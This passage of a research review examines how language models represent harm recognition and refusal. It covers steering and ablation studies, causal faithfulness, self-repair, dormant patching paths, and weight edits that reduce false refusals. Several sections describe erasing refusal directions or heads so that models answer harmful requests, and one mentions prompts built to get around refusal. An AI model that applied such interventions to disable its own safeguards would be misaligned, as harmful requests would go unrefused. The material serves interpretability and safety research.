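If the refusal direction did neither, both answers would stay normal.

The evidence about the harm direction is stronger. The same push makes a model refuse an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" to the question about harm, and a preference for a particular word can't explain both. Reversing the push on harmful prompts changed "Certainly" to "No". But the harm direction also causes refusals, and the refusal signal was not held fixed, so these results show that recognition influences refusal but don't show that one can change without the other.

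Zhao and colleagues have further evidence that the harm signal can persist when refusal fails. They built a classifier based on the signal and tested it on persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. It identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts. The signal may also partly predate safety training. According to *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of the OLMo model, harm directions from late in pretraining had modest effects on the finished model, much weaker than those of directions from later training stages.

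### Knowing without acting

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, report a double dissociation in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared activations with and without the attention heads that matter most for refusal. Their harm axis separates harmful from harmless prompts when those heads are disabled. Their refusal axis comes from an interaction contrast, which is the change the heads make to activations on harmful prompts minus the change they make on harmless ones.

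To test the harm axis, they wrote 100 ambiguous prompts, such as a question about the most effective way to silence someone, which could concern a noisy neighbor or a murder. They then pushed the models along the axis and counted how often the reply treated the prompt as harmful. To test the refusal axis, they pushed the models along it on harmless prompts that the models did not normally refuse, 100 each from the Alpaca and Guanaco datasets.

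| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm axis: prompts treated as harmful | 42% | 74% | 96% |
| Harm axis: share of those refused | 9.5% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Refusal axis: Alpaca prompts refused | 96% | 42% | 18% |
| Refusal axis: Guanaco prompts refused | 64% | 6% | 28% |

Llama comes closest to a dissociation between harm recognition and refusal. Intervening on the harm axis often changed how Llama interpreted a prompt, but it refused only 4 of the 100 prompts. Most of the affected replies contained dark or harmful material with a warning. Mistral and Qwen refused 69 and 90 of the 100 prompts, respectively, so changing harm recognition in those models usually changed refusal too.

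Llama's result has another possible explanation. Half of the prompts asked for stories, and a model shouldn't necessarily refuse to write a grim story. The push might also have promoted grim words without changing any judgment, because the harm axis in Llama's last layer points toward words for forbidden topics. A yes-or-no question about harm, asked in both forms, would help rule this out.

In Qwen, the names of the axes may be misleading. Pushing along the harm axis made the model refuse 90% of the ambiguous prompts, while pushing along the refusal axis made it refuse only 18% and 28% of the harmless ones. These rates aren't directly comparable because the prompts were different, but an axis that controls refusal so weakly is probably a poor estimate of Qwen's refusal signal.

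With the refusal heads disabled, Wu and colleagues also increased the harm signal on harmful prompts by factors of up to 20, and the refusal rate stayed at 0%. They take this as direct evidence that recognition and refusal are disentangled. But the rate would also stay at 0% if recognition caused refusal only through those heads. The result shows that increasing the harm signal this way doesn't cause refusal when the heads are disabled, which leaves open whether the heads and the harm signal work independently when both are intact.

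Wu and colleagues report how often the refusal axis made models refuse harmless prompts, but not whether it also led them to regard those prompts as harmful, so its effect on recognition is unknown. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues have therefore shown a full double dissociation. Combining the stronger half of each study wouldn't produce one either, because the halves use different models, directions and measures of judgment. The experiments do show that the two directions have different effects, and that pushing Llama 3.1 8B toward harmful interpretations doesn't necessarily make it refuse.

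### Separation that varies with depth and training

The angle between the two directions depends on the layer and on how researchers derive the directions, so it doesn't establish whether the two components are independent. Wu and colleagues found axes that were strongly opposed in early layers (cosine similarity about −0.9) and nearly perpendicular in deep ones. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived directions from average activations in the same Llama model. Those directions were most alike around layer 12 and less alike in late layers.

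At layer 27, Chua and colleagues found a double dissociation between the harm and refusal signals, using prompts that people had designed to get around refusal. One kind of prompt left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low, and another kind did the reverse. This shows that the signals can vary separately, but the evidence is observational. The model complied with the second kind of prompt even though its refusal signal was high, so a signal along the refusal direction is evidently not always enough to produce a refusal.

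Chua and colleagues regard the separation as a weakness because a model that recognizes harm may still fail to refuse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to activate both signals together on harmful prompts, and the two directions became much more alike in the trained layers and later ones. A dissociation found in one version of a model may therefore not hold in the next, so developers who rely on it have to repeat the test after each round of training.

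## When interventions mislead: cancellation, backup routes and dormant paths

Researchers usually judge whether a component matters by ablating it and checking whether refusals drop. This test can be wrong in either direction, because a second component may cancel the effect of the first or make up for its loss, and an intervention may act through a path that the network never uses on real prompts.

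Cancellation takes only two components. Suppose A contributes to refusal, R, and also influences a component C that contributes to refusal too:

R = 2A + C

| How C responds to A | R when A = 0 | R when A = 1 | Visible effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (C = 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C = −A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C = −2A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's direct contribution is the same in all three rows, but C hides half of it in the second row and all of it in the third.

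### What faithfulness assumes

Causal faithfulness, the assumption that every causal connection shows up as a statistical dependence, excludes the third row. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, define it using a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. For any variables X and Y and any set of other variables Z,

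X and Y are independent given Z ⇒ Z blocks every path between X and Y in the graph

(A path through a shared effect counts as blocked unless Z includes that effect or something further downstream of it.)

Noise doesn't prevent a violation. If C = −2A + ε, where ε is noise unrelated to A, then R = 2A − 2A + ε = ε, so R is independent of A even though the graph has an arrow from A to R and a second route through C.

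Near cancellation can be just as misleading as exact cancellation. If C = −1.98A, raising A by 1 changes R by only 0.02, which a small experiment won't detect. The usual defense of the assumption addresses only exact cancellation, which it treats as a coincidence because if C's coefficient could be any number between −3 and 3, the probability that it is exactly −2 is zero.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how common near misses are. They generated 10,000 random linear systems for each setting, with connection strengths between −1 and 1, and checked whether any correlation that the graph allows to be nonzero fell below a threshold. In systems of 10 variables with two neighbors each on average, nearly all had at least one correlation below 0.1, about 90% had one below 0.01, and about 70% had one below 0.001. A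 system counts if even one correlation is weak, and ten variables have up to 11,520 correlations, one for each pair and each set of other variables to hold constant. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes roughly 40,000 samples.

Parallel routes make near misses more likely. Suppose one variable influences another only through eight parallel intermediate variables. Uhler and colleagues prove that at least 1 − (1 − λ)^1032 of such systems have a correlation below λ, which is 64% for λ = 0.001. For ten variables arranged in a branching tree, with a single route between any two, the bound at the same λ is 0.9%. Requiring strong connections greatly reduces near misses in trees but hardly helps with parallel routes, because strong routes can also cancel. In a transformer, an early layer can affect the output along many routes through the residual stream, so near-cancellation may be common there.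 This extrapolates from random linear systems to trained, non-linear ones.

Uhler and colleagues point out that much of the difficulty disappears if researchers know the causal order of the variables, because they can then test each connection while holding the other variables constant. Researchers know the order of a network's layers, but these tests also need each variable to have some variation of its own, and activations have none. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the basic case, in which X affects Y, Y affects Z, and Y is a fixed function of X. Once X is known, Y can't vary, so it is independent of Z even though it causes Z. In a language model, every activation is a fixed function of the prompt, so on any one prompt no activation depends statistically on any other.

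*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists exclusive-or connections as another source of faithfulness violations. Suppose a model adds a disclaimer when exactly one of two signals is active, and each signal is independently active half the time. The disclaimer then appears in half of the runs whether or not the first signal is active.

Intervention solves both of these problems, because a researcher can change one activation while keeping the prompt and the other signal the same. It doesn't solve cancellation. In the third row of the table, setting A by hand still leaves R at 0.

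### Systems selected for balance

Exact cancellation can still occur, even if it has zero probability under random sampling, when something selects for balance. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. Almost all real numbers are irrational, but people encounter rational ones all the time because they don't draw numbers at random.

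Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies with tides and seasons. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together keep their salt balance steady. The water affects the cells in several ways, but over the range of conditions the slugs live in, their internal salinity is independent of the salinity outside. Slugs with poorly balanced mechanisms were less likely to leave offspring, so evolution favored parameter values that violate faithfulness.

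Training also selects, since it adjusts weights to lower the loss. A developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests equally often however politely the user asks. Politeness might then have no effect inside the network, or it might reduce refusals along one path while a second path offsets the reduction. In the second case, politeness would appear irrelevant until someone removed the offsetting path.

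The analogy is imperfect because slugs encounter changes in salinity throughout their lives, whereas ordinary training never removes an attention layer. Training therefore does not directly reward a network for coping with an ablation.

### A backup route that leaves every equation intact

The first toy model contains an exact cancellation. Its main route is A = H, its backup is B = H(1 − A), and R = A + B. On a harmful prompt H is 1, so if someone sets A to any value a,

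R = a + (1 − a) = 1

Each unit of A adds 1 to refusal directly and subtracts 1 through B, so removing A changes nothing. The refusal ends only if both routes are removed.

Faithfulness fails here, but modularity holds throughout. Setting A to 0 overrides only A's equation, as Woodward's definition requires. B still follows its own equation, which gives B = 1 when H = 1 and A = 0. So an ablation that has no effect doesn't show that the network lacks separate mechanisms.

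### Mitchell's knockouts and Boone's reply

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell drew a different conclusion from genetics. In a knockout experiment, researchers disable one gene in an animal, usually a mouse, and look for changes. According to Mitchell, up to 30% of these experiments produce little or no evident change, although other estimates are 10% to 15%.

If disabling a gene changes nothing, a duplicate gene may have replaced it, so researchers can disable both. If there is still no change, Mitchell argues, the genetic network may have reorganized so that the remaining genes interact differently. A gene's contribution then depends on whether another gene is present, so researchers can't disrupt the two independently, and modularity fails. Mitchell concludes that such systems require new concepts of causation and new methods for studying it.

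Boone replies that many of the missing effects may be undiscovered. When the German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 lines of knockout mice, it found previously unknown changes in 95% of them. Mice without one receptor gene seemed normal in many tests until experimenters made them swim for a stress test and noticed that they stayed wet longer. Ablation studies can also miss effects if they measure only a few behaviors.

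Boone's main argument is that compensation can be an ordinary effect of the intervention. Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the cerebellum, fire in bursts that depend heavily on sodium current. When experimenters used a drug to reduce that current by up to about 50%, the cells kept bursting. The drug changed the shape of the cell's electrical pulse, which reduced the opposing flow of potassium, but the relation between potassium and bursting stayed the same. Similarly, the backup's output in the toy model changes, but its equation stays the same.

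A related experiment is harder for Boone to explain. Mice bred without the gene for one type of sodium channel also had bursting Purkinje cells, but these cells had more calcium channels, and their potassium current responded less to calcium. This time a relation between variables had changed. Boone answers that the change was still a downstream effect of the knockout, but accepts that a system may be modular on one timescale but appear non-modular on a longer one.

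Ablating a component of a neural network during a run can't change any weights, so Boone's reply succeeds. If a developer ablates a component and then retrains the network, the functions of the remaining components can change, and Mitchell's description may fit.

Boone also observes that compensation usually works only within limits. Blocking much more of the sodium current would have disrupted the bursts and shown that they depend on it, so testing an intervention at only one strength can miss such a dependence.

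### Self-repair in language models

In self-repair, a behavior partly survives an ablation because later components offset the loss. McGrath and colleagues found this in the language model Chinchilla 7B in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. On a factual recall task, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the effect of removing that layer. Some layers contributed a lot but could be removed with little damage, and compensation typically restored about 70% of the original output. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so a network can develop self-repair without being trained to cope with missing parts.

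In 2024, Rushing and Nanda followed with what Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) call the most systematic study of self-repair up to that point. Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to a small number of late neurons that oppose an earlier attention head, and oppose it less when that head is ablated. They attributed another part to normalization, the rescaling that transformers apply to the residual stream. Suppose a head contributes 3 units to the stream and everything else contributes 4 in a perpendicular direction, for a total length of 5. Dividing by the length turns the 4 into 0.8. Without the head, the length is 4 and the same signal becomes 1, which is 25% stronger even though no other component has responded. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

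### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

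Instead of just removing the core's signal, they varied it. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. A dose λ sets the activation to

m − λΔ/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it its value on the other statement. Zero ablation is then a dose of 2m/Δ, where m is the mean of the two values and Δ is the other statement's value minus the normal one, so the dose varies from pair to pair. If a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to 0 on the true statement is a dose of −2, which overshoots the false statement's value. If the outputs are 4.2 and 3.8, the dose is −20. Zero ablation can therefore be a very different intervention on one prompt than on another.

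At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of individual later units, such as neurons. They replaced a unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in the mirror-image way, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right verdict fell. This drop is the unit's contribution, E. Between doses of −1 and 1, it roughly followed a straight line:

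E(λ) = own + γλ

Here own is the unit's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is its dependence on the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, and one with a positive γ is a relay. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 at a dose of 0. If an ablation happens to give a dose of 0, the counterweight's contribution rises by 3. Two-thirds of that increase comes from the end of its normal opposition, although all of it would look like help recruited in response to the ablation.

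Of the 81 later directions that the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. Out-of-sample R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the four model families, and the median error was 9% of a direction's range. A unit that switched on only when the core failed would have stayed flat and then risen, rather than following a straight line.

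These results support a smooth, roughly proportional response. They don't establish an exact law for each of the 68 directions, because a slope can differ reliably from zero even when a line fits poorly. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doses lay between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would have predicted well. The response leveled off beyond a dose of −1.

They also claim that compensation is present before any ablation. In one sense this has to be true, since the later components' functions already existed. Even the toy model's backup, which contributes nothing in ordinary runs, has a fixed slope of −1 on harmful prompts. The more informative finding is that some counterweights measurably oppose the right verdict in the intact model. A measure of alignment computed from the weights alone also predicted which directions depended most on the core, with a rank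 correlation of 0.73. Instruction training didn't create the response, since the models showed it before that training. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked.

Their only other test was on the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, all seven as counterweights. Neither task involves refusal, and it is still unclear whether the law extends to other behaviors, especially ones that unfold over a longer answer.

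There is little evidence about self-repair in safety behaviors. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) ablated attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models. It lists self-repair as one limit on what ablation can achieve, citing Rushing and Nanda. In the experiment by Wollschläger and colleagues, erasing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, whereas self-repair would be expected to strengthen it.

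A dose experiment on refusal would need pairs of requests that differ mainly in harmfulness, such as how to silence a phone and how to silence a witness. Researchers could vary the output of a component that carries the refusal signal by degrees and measure how strongly the model prefers to open with a refusal. If later components were found to counteract that component, single ablations would have underestimated its contribution.

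### Waking a dormant path

Patching can also produce an effect that the network doesn't produce on its own. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with three hidden units. In a version about refusal, x is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

R = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ produces refusals. The first unit, h₁, tracks harm but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, is connected to the output but is 0 on every prompt, so its path is dormant. Now take the direction v that points equally along h₁ and h₂:

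| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, with v patched from harmful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, with v erased | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless, with h₁ and h₂ patched in full | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two prompts differ along v because h₁ differs. Patching this difference moves h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, which activates the dormant path. Patching v makes the network refuse a harmless prompt, and erasing v stops it from refusing a harmful one. By the measures used for single components, v scores 1 on both necessity and sufficiency, even though the network refuses without using either unit.

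The error can also make refusal look more separable than it is. If the network also used h₃ to sort abusive posts, steering along v would change refusals but not sorting. A researcher might then report a separate refusal mechanism, even though the only mechanism the network uses for refusal is shared with sorting.

Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching only what remains. In this example, only h₂ remains, and it is 0 on both prompts, so the effect disappears. They also compare how much the two parts vary across real examples, because a dormant part hardly varies.

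A related check is to patch the whole component, as in the last row of the table. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that one misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' study of the name task reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP gave −8% on the same measure. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the direction Makelov and colleagues validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. Checking that the patch is no larger than natural differences between activations doesn't help either, because the patch along v passes that check. Its length is about 0.71, while the two prompts' activations differ by about 1.41.

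In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that such effects can still be meaningful. That is reasonable if the aim is to control refusal, because v does so in this network. But v is misleading if the aim is to find out how the network refuses ordinary harmful prompts.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to find backup routes is to remove several components together. Runs without interventions can't reveal these routes, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help. In a network where two nodes each copy the input and the output is 1 when either node is 1, the two one-node circuits tie for smallest, but both are incomplete. Silencing one node at a time distinguishes the complete two-node circuit from them.

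The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids testing most of these combinations by starting from heads already known to carry out the task and measuring how much more each remaining head matters once those are removed. On the name task, it removed the three main heads and ranked the other 141. A randomly chosen head from the eight already documented backups ranked above a randomly chosen head outside that group 94% of the time. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model gave 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The method depends on finding the main heads first, and each additional removal takes the network further from the conditions in which it was trained.

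Researchers can also hold later components at their original values. In the toy model, removing A while keeping B at 0 lowers refusal from 1 to 0, which shows A's direct contribution. In the earlier linear example, holding C constant recovers A's full effect of 2. But these results describe a network whose later components can't respond to the removal, and a developer who removes A from a working model will get that response as well. Holding too much constant also hides real effects. If a researcher removes the toy model's harm signal, H, but keeps both A and B at their original values, the model still refuses and H appears irrelevant.

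Graded doses show whether a result depends on the intervention's strength and keep the changes within the range of real activations, but they require matched pairs of prompts and several runs for each component. Ahmad and colleagues also had to identify the core before they could vary it.

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) replaces faithfulness with a weaker condition that permits cancellation. One variable is a "most immediate child" of another if a direct arrow is the only route between them. The condition requires that an intervention on a variable change its most immediate children, including those that become most immediate when researchers fix other variables.

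When R = 2A + C and C = −2A, R isn't a most immediate child of A, because A also affects R through C. The condition therefore doesn't require R to change when A does. It does require C to change, and C does. If researchers then hold C fixed, changing A by 1 changes R by 2 through the direct route. Together, the two tests recover all the connections from A, even though A's total effect on R is zero.

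In linear systems, a version of this condition based on averages requires only that no individual connection be too weak. Mazaheri and colleagues ran simulations with 10 variables and about 25 connections. When paths canceled, two methods based on conditional independence tests made about 15 to 19 errors per graph, while their own method recovered most of the structure. In ordinary random graphs, their method had no clear advantage when the interventions were weak.

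The unrestricted method makes one intervention per variable and then up to one more per pair, some of which fix all variables but one. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, that could mean 10,440 interventions, with as many as 143 heads fixed at once. If researchers can fix only a few variables at a time, the method may keep connections that don't exist. It also assumes that no unmeasured variable influences two of the measured ones, which is hard to guarantee when the variables are concepts that researchers have proposed, such as "harm recognized".

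Even this weaker condition can fail if an intervention leaves a connection inactive. In the toy model, setting the backup route to 0 has no effect on an ordinary run, because it is already 0. If researchers fix the harm signal at 0 while testing whether A influences B, they will find no effect, because B = 0 · (1 − A) is 0 for every value of A. To find an inactive backup, they have to keep the harm signal on and either remove the main route or activate the backup directly.

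## What each test result implies for targeted editing

A targeted edit is a change to weights or activations meant to alter one behavior and leave the rest unchanged. A test result that supports one kind of edit may be poor evidence for another.

Steering changes activations only while the model runs, so the developer can undo it by turning it off. Weight editing overwrites selected weights, such as those of a single MLP layer, and can have the same effect as steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* that erasing a direction on every run is equivalent to removing it once from the weights that write to the residual stream. In constrained fine-tuning, the developer supplies new examples and a restriction, such as freezing some weights or penalizing changes in the answers to ordinary prompts. Gradient descent then determines the change, so the developer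 knows less in advance about what it will affect.

After any of these edits, the developer has to measure whether the target behavior changed, whether other behaviors stayed the same, and whether the change lasts when someone trains the model further. The last measurement needs a control, because further training also changes models that nobody has edited. If each term is a rate of false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), then

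share that lasts = (unedited, retrained − edited, retrained) / (unedited − edited)

Suppose an edit lowers a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 40% to 10%. The developer then fine-tunes the edited and unedited models on the same customer-service data, and their refusal rates become 25% and 30%. The gap between the two models has shrunk from 30 points to 5, so 17% of the edit's effect remains. Comparing the edited model's 25% with the original 40% would have suggested that half of the effect remained.

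### From test result to edit

| Test result | Edit it supports | Likely failure if the editor goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Safety updates overlap with other updates | Fine-tuning, with refusals retested afterward | Blocking the shared directions costs skill and still doesn't protect refusals |
| Invariance test passed | One edit for all the environments tested | The edit misfires in an untested environment |
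| Invariance test failed | A separately tuned edit for each environment | An edit that works in one language removes justified refusals in another |
| One component changes the target, with small side effects | The same intervention, at the strength tested | Damage to an ability that nobody tested |
| One component changes the target, with large side effects | None until the editor finds a narrower component or a later point | The other behavior changes too |
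| Two components are independent under paired intervention | Steering either one alone | Retraining one also changes the other |
| A backup route exists | An edit to both routes, or to the point where they join | The edit has no effect, and the editor makes it stronger until it does damage |

Overlap between weight updates is mainly a warning about fine-tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* reports that blocking the directions used by safety training removes useful learning along with the harm. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, freezing the weights that mattered most for refusal did little to protect it. Developers can still fine-tune, but they have to check refusals directly instead of relying on a protected region. Overlap doesn't rule out steering, because two behaviors can share weights and still respond to different directions.

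If a mechanism fails the invariance test, an edit of fixed size can have different effects in different environments. Suppose a model refuses when its harm score is above 5 in English and above 8 in Korean. In both languages, harmless medical questions score 6 and dangerous ones score 9, so the model wrongly refuses the harmless questions in English. Lowering every score by 2 fixes this, because the harmless questions now score 4 and the dangerous ones, at 7, are still refused. In Korean, the same edit brings the dangerous questions below the threshold, and the model answers them. If the threshold had been 5 in both languages, the edit would have worked in both, though it would still need testing in a third.

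When changing one component alters the target behavior with few side effects, the same change can serve as the edit. The experiment directly supports steering that component in the same way and by the same amount. It gives weaker support for steering more strongly, and weaker still for retraining the component's weights, which changes how the component responds to every prompt. The main danger is damage to an ability the test set doesn't cover. In the experiment on math word problems, for example, the test set could have left out arithmetic.

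If the side effects are large, the component probably has more than one function. Editing at a later point can avoid these side effects, as changing R instead of H does in the first toy model. But the model may have merged the reasons for refusing by that point, so lowering R would remove justified refusals along with false ones.

If two components are independent under paired intervention, that result supports steering one of them, or steering both and expecting their effects to add on the scale the researcher measured. The result doesn't carry over to training, which can change both components at once.

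A backup route can make a correct edit look useless, as it does in the first toy model. A stronger version of the same edit won't help, and in a real network it may push activations outside their normal range. Editing both routes solves the problem but isn't always desirable. If the main route produced the false refusals and the backup responded only to real harm, a developer would want to weaken only the main route.

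### Finding a mechanism and editing it

The table is based on the assumption that knowing which component produces a behavior helps a developer change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on factual knowledge and found almost no support for it.

The study used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate them. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" lowers it to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighboring layers and records how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that restore a lot supposedly carry the fact.

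Next, they used a method called ROME to edit one MLP layer at a time so that the model would give a false answer. Each edit's rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible, the same ratio that Ivanova used for compliance. If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, rewrite scores should rise with the tracing results. At layer 6, the usual place for these edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

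These figures are limited because ROME scored so high that there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

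An edit in one layer may override information that accumulated in others. Suppose layer 5 adds 3 units in favor of "Seattle" and layer 9 adds nothing. Tracing would point to layer 5 because it measures what each layer already contributes. An editor could still change the answer by making layer 9 add 10 units in favor of "Paris", provided that layer 9 can supply that much.

In this example, however, the 3 units for "Seattle" are still there, and later training that shrinks the 10 units to 2 would bring the old answer back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) tested edits for this kind of failure. Models recall a fact in two stages. Some MLP layers look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only a component's effect on the output, including causal tracing, tend to find the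 later stage. The researchers instead used the model's intermediate activations to locate the lookup layers. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components so that the model would name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and did this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Retraining the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes, then testing them on the other half, checked whether the original facts were still there. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by output tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Edits to the lookup layers also carried over better to multiple-choice questions, producing the new answer more often than the alternatives did by more than 40 percentage points. After the output-traced edits, classifiers trained on early-layer activations could still identify the original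 sport almost perfectly.

The two papers are compatible, since Hase and colleagues mostly measured whether a new answer appeared, and Guo, Syed and colleagues measured whether the old one was gone. The second result is also limited, because the relearning comparison comes from one task. On a dataset of more varied facts, retraining recovered nothing under any method, and when the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most choices of which component to edit worked about equally well.

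In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which locating a mechanism helped resolve an ambiguity in the training data. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so the classifier could not have learned which of the two to use, even from more of the same data. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation with a few interpretable directions. They then traced which features the classifier used, had a person pick out the irrelevant ones, and erased those. The classifier generalized better afterward. Safety training that always pairs violent wording with refusal creates the same ambiguity, and a developer could look for features that respond to the wording alone.

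### Reducing false refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues edited their models to try to stop them from refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill the lights in a room, without weakening justified refusals. Many developers would want an edit like this.

The true refusal vector, v, is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The false refusal vector, w, is computed the same way, but with harmless prompts that look harmful in place of the harmful ones. Both vectors were computed from 128 prompts of each kind. In Llama 2 7B, erasing w raised the share of harmful-looking harmless prompts that the model answered from 14.8% to 100%, but it also raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 2.3% to 46.1%. In the table's terms, w is a component with a large side effect.

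To get a narrower component, they subtracted the part of w that lies along v:

w′ = w − λ v(v · w)

where v has length 1, and λ is 1 for full removal and less for partial removal. Suppose v = (1, 0), w = (0.8, 0.6), and a harmful prompt produces the activation (2, 0). Erasing w from this activation lowers the true refusal signal from 2 to 0.72. With λ = 1, w′ points along (0, 1), and erasing it leaves the signal at 2. With λ = 0.5, the signal falls to about 1.38.

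With λ = 1, Llama 2 7B answered 65.6% of the suspicious-looking prompts and only 3.1% of the harmful ones. The table shows the same edit in the other four models, with rates before and after. The first set of harmful requests comes from the same sources as the prompts behind the vectors, and the second is a separate set of 100:

| Model | Suspicious but harmless, answered | Harmful, answered | Harmful, separate set, answered | Accuracy on a knowledge test |
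|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% | 5% → 5% | 52.9% → 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% | 4% → 6% | 66.9% → 66.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% | 2% → 4% | 53.6% → 53.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% | 5% → 5% | 63.8% → 63.4% |

The edit clearly changed its target and had little effect on general ability. The small effect on general ability is partly due to selection, because Wang, Hu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed the model's first-word probabilities too much. Their general tests also omit tasks that depend on recognizing harm, such as sorting abusive posts. The effect on justified refusals was small, but with only 100 prompts, a rise from 4% to 6% is compatible with no change or with a rise of about 8 points.

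The improvement was much smaller on harmless prompts from other sources. The four models answered 13 to 26 percentage points more of the prompts from the source used to derive the vector. The gain was 2 to 11 points on a selection from a second test, and results on another test ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Some models already answered most of the prompts in that last set, but Llama 2 13B and 70B each refused a third of them before the edit and about as many afterward. False refusal therefore seems to have causes that this vector doesn't capture. A developer who wants to reduce false refusals of medical questions would have to derive and test a vector on such questions.

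Erasing the unmodified w in Llama 2 7B completely ended refusals of the original prompts, so there is no sign of a backup route for those refusals. It is less certain that they are independent of justified refusals. Making w′ perpendicular to v protects v only at the point of intervention, so the evidence that justified refusals survive comes from the measured rates. Wang, Hu and colleagues also tried adding v while erasing w′. This made Llama 2 7B refuse more harmful requests but lowered its general performance, so they recommend only erasing w′.

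A developer can lower λ to reduce refusals of harmless requests, but the model then answers more harmful ones. Asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at λ = 1, answered with odd warnings about the health of the fish at 0.8, and answered normally at 0.6. As λ fell, the share of harmful requests answered rose quickly in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, for which the researchers suggest values between 0.8 and 1, and slowly in Llama 2 13B.

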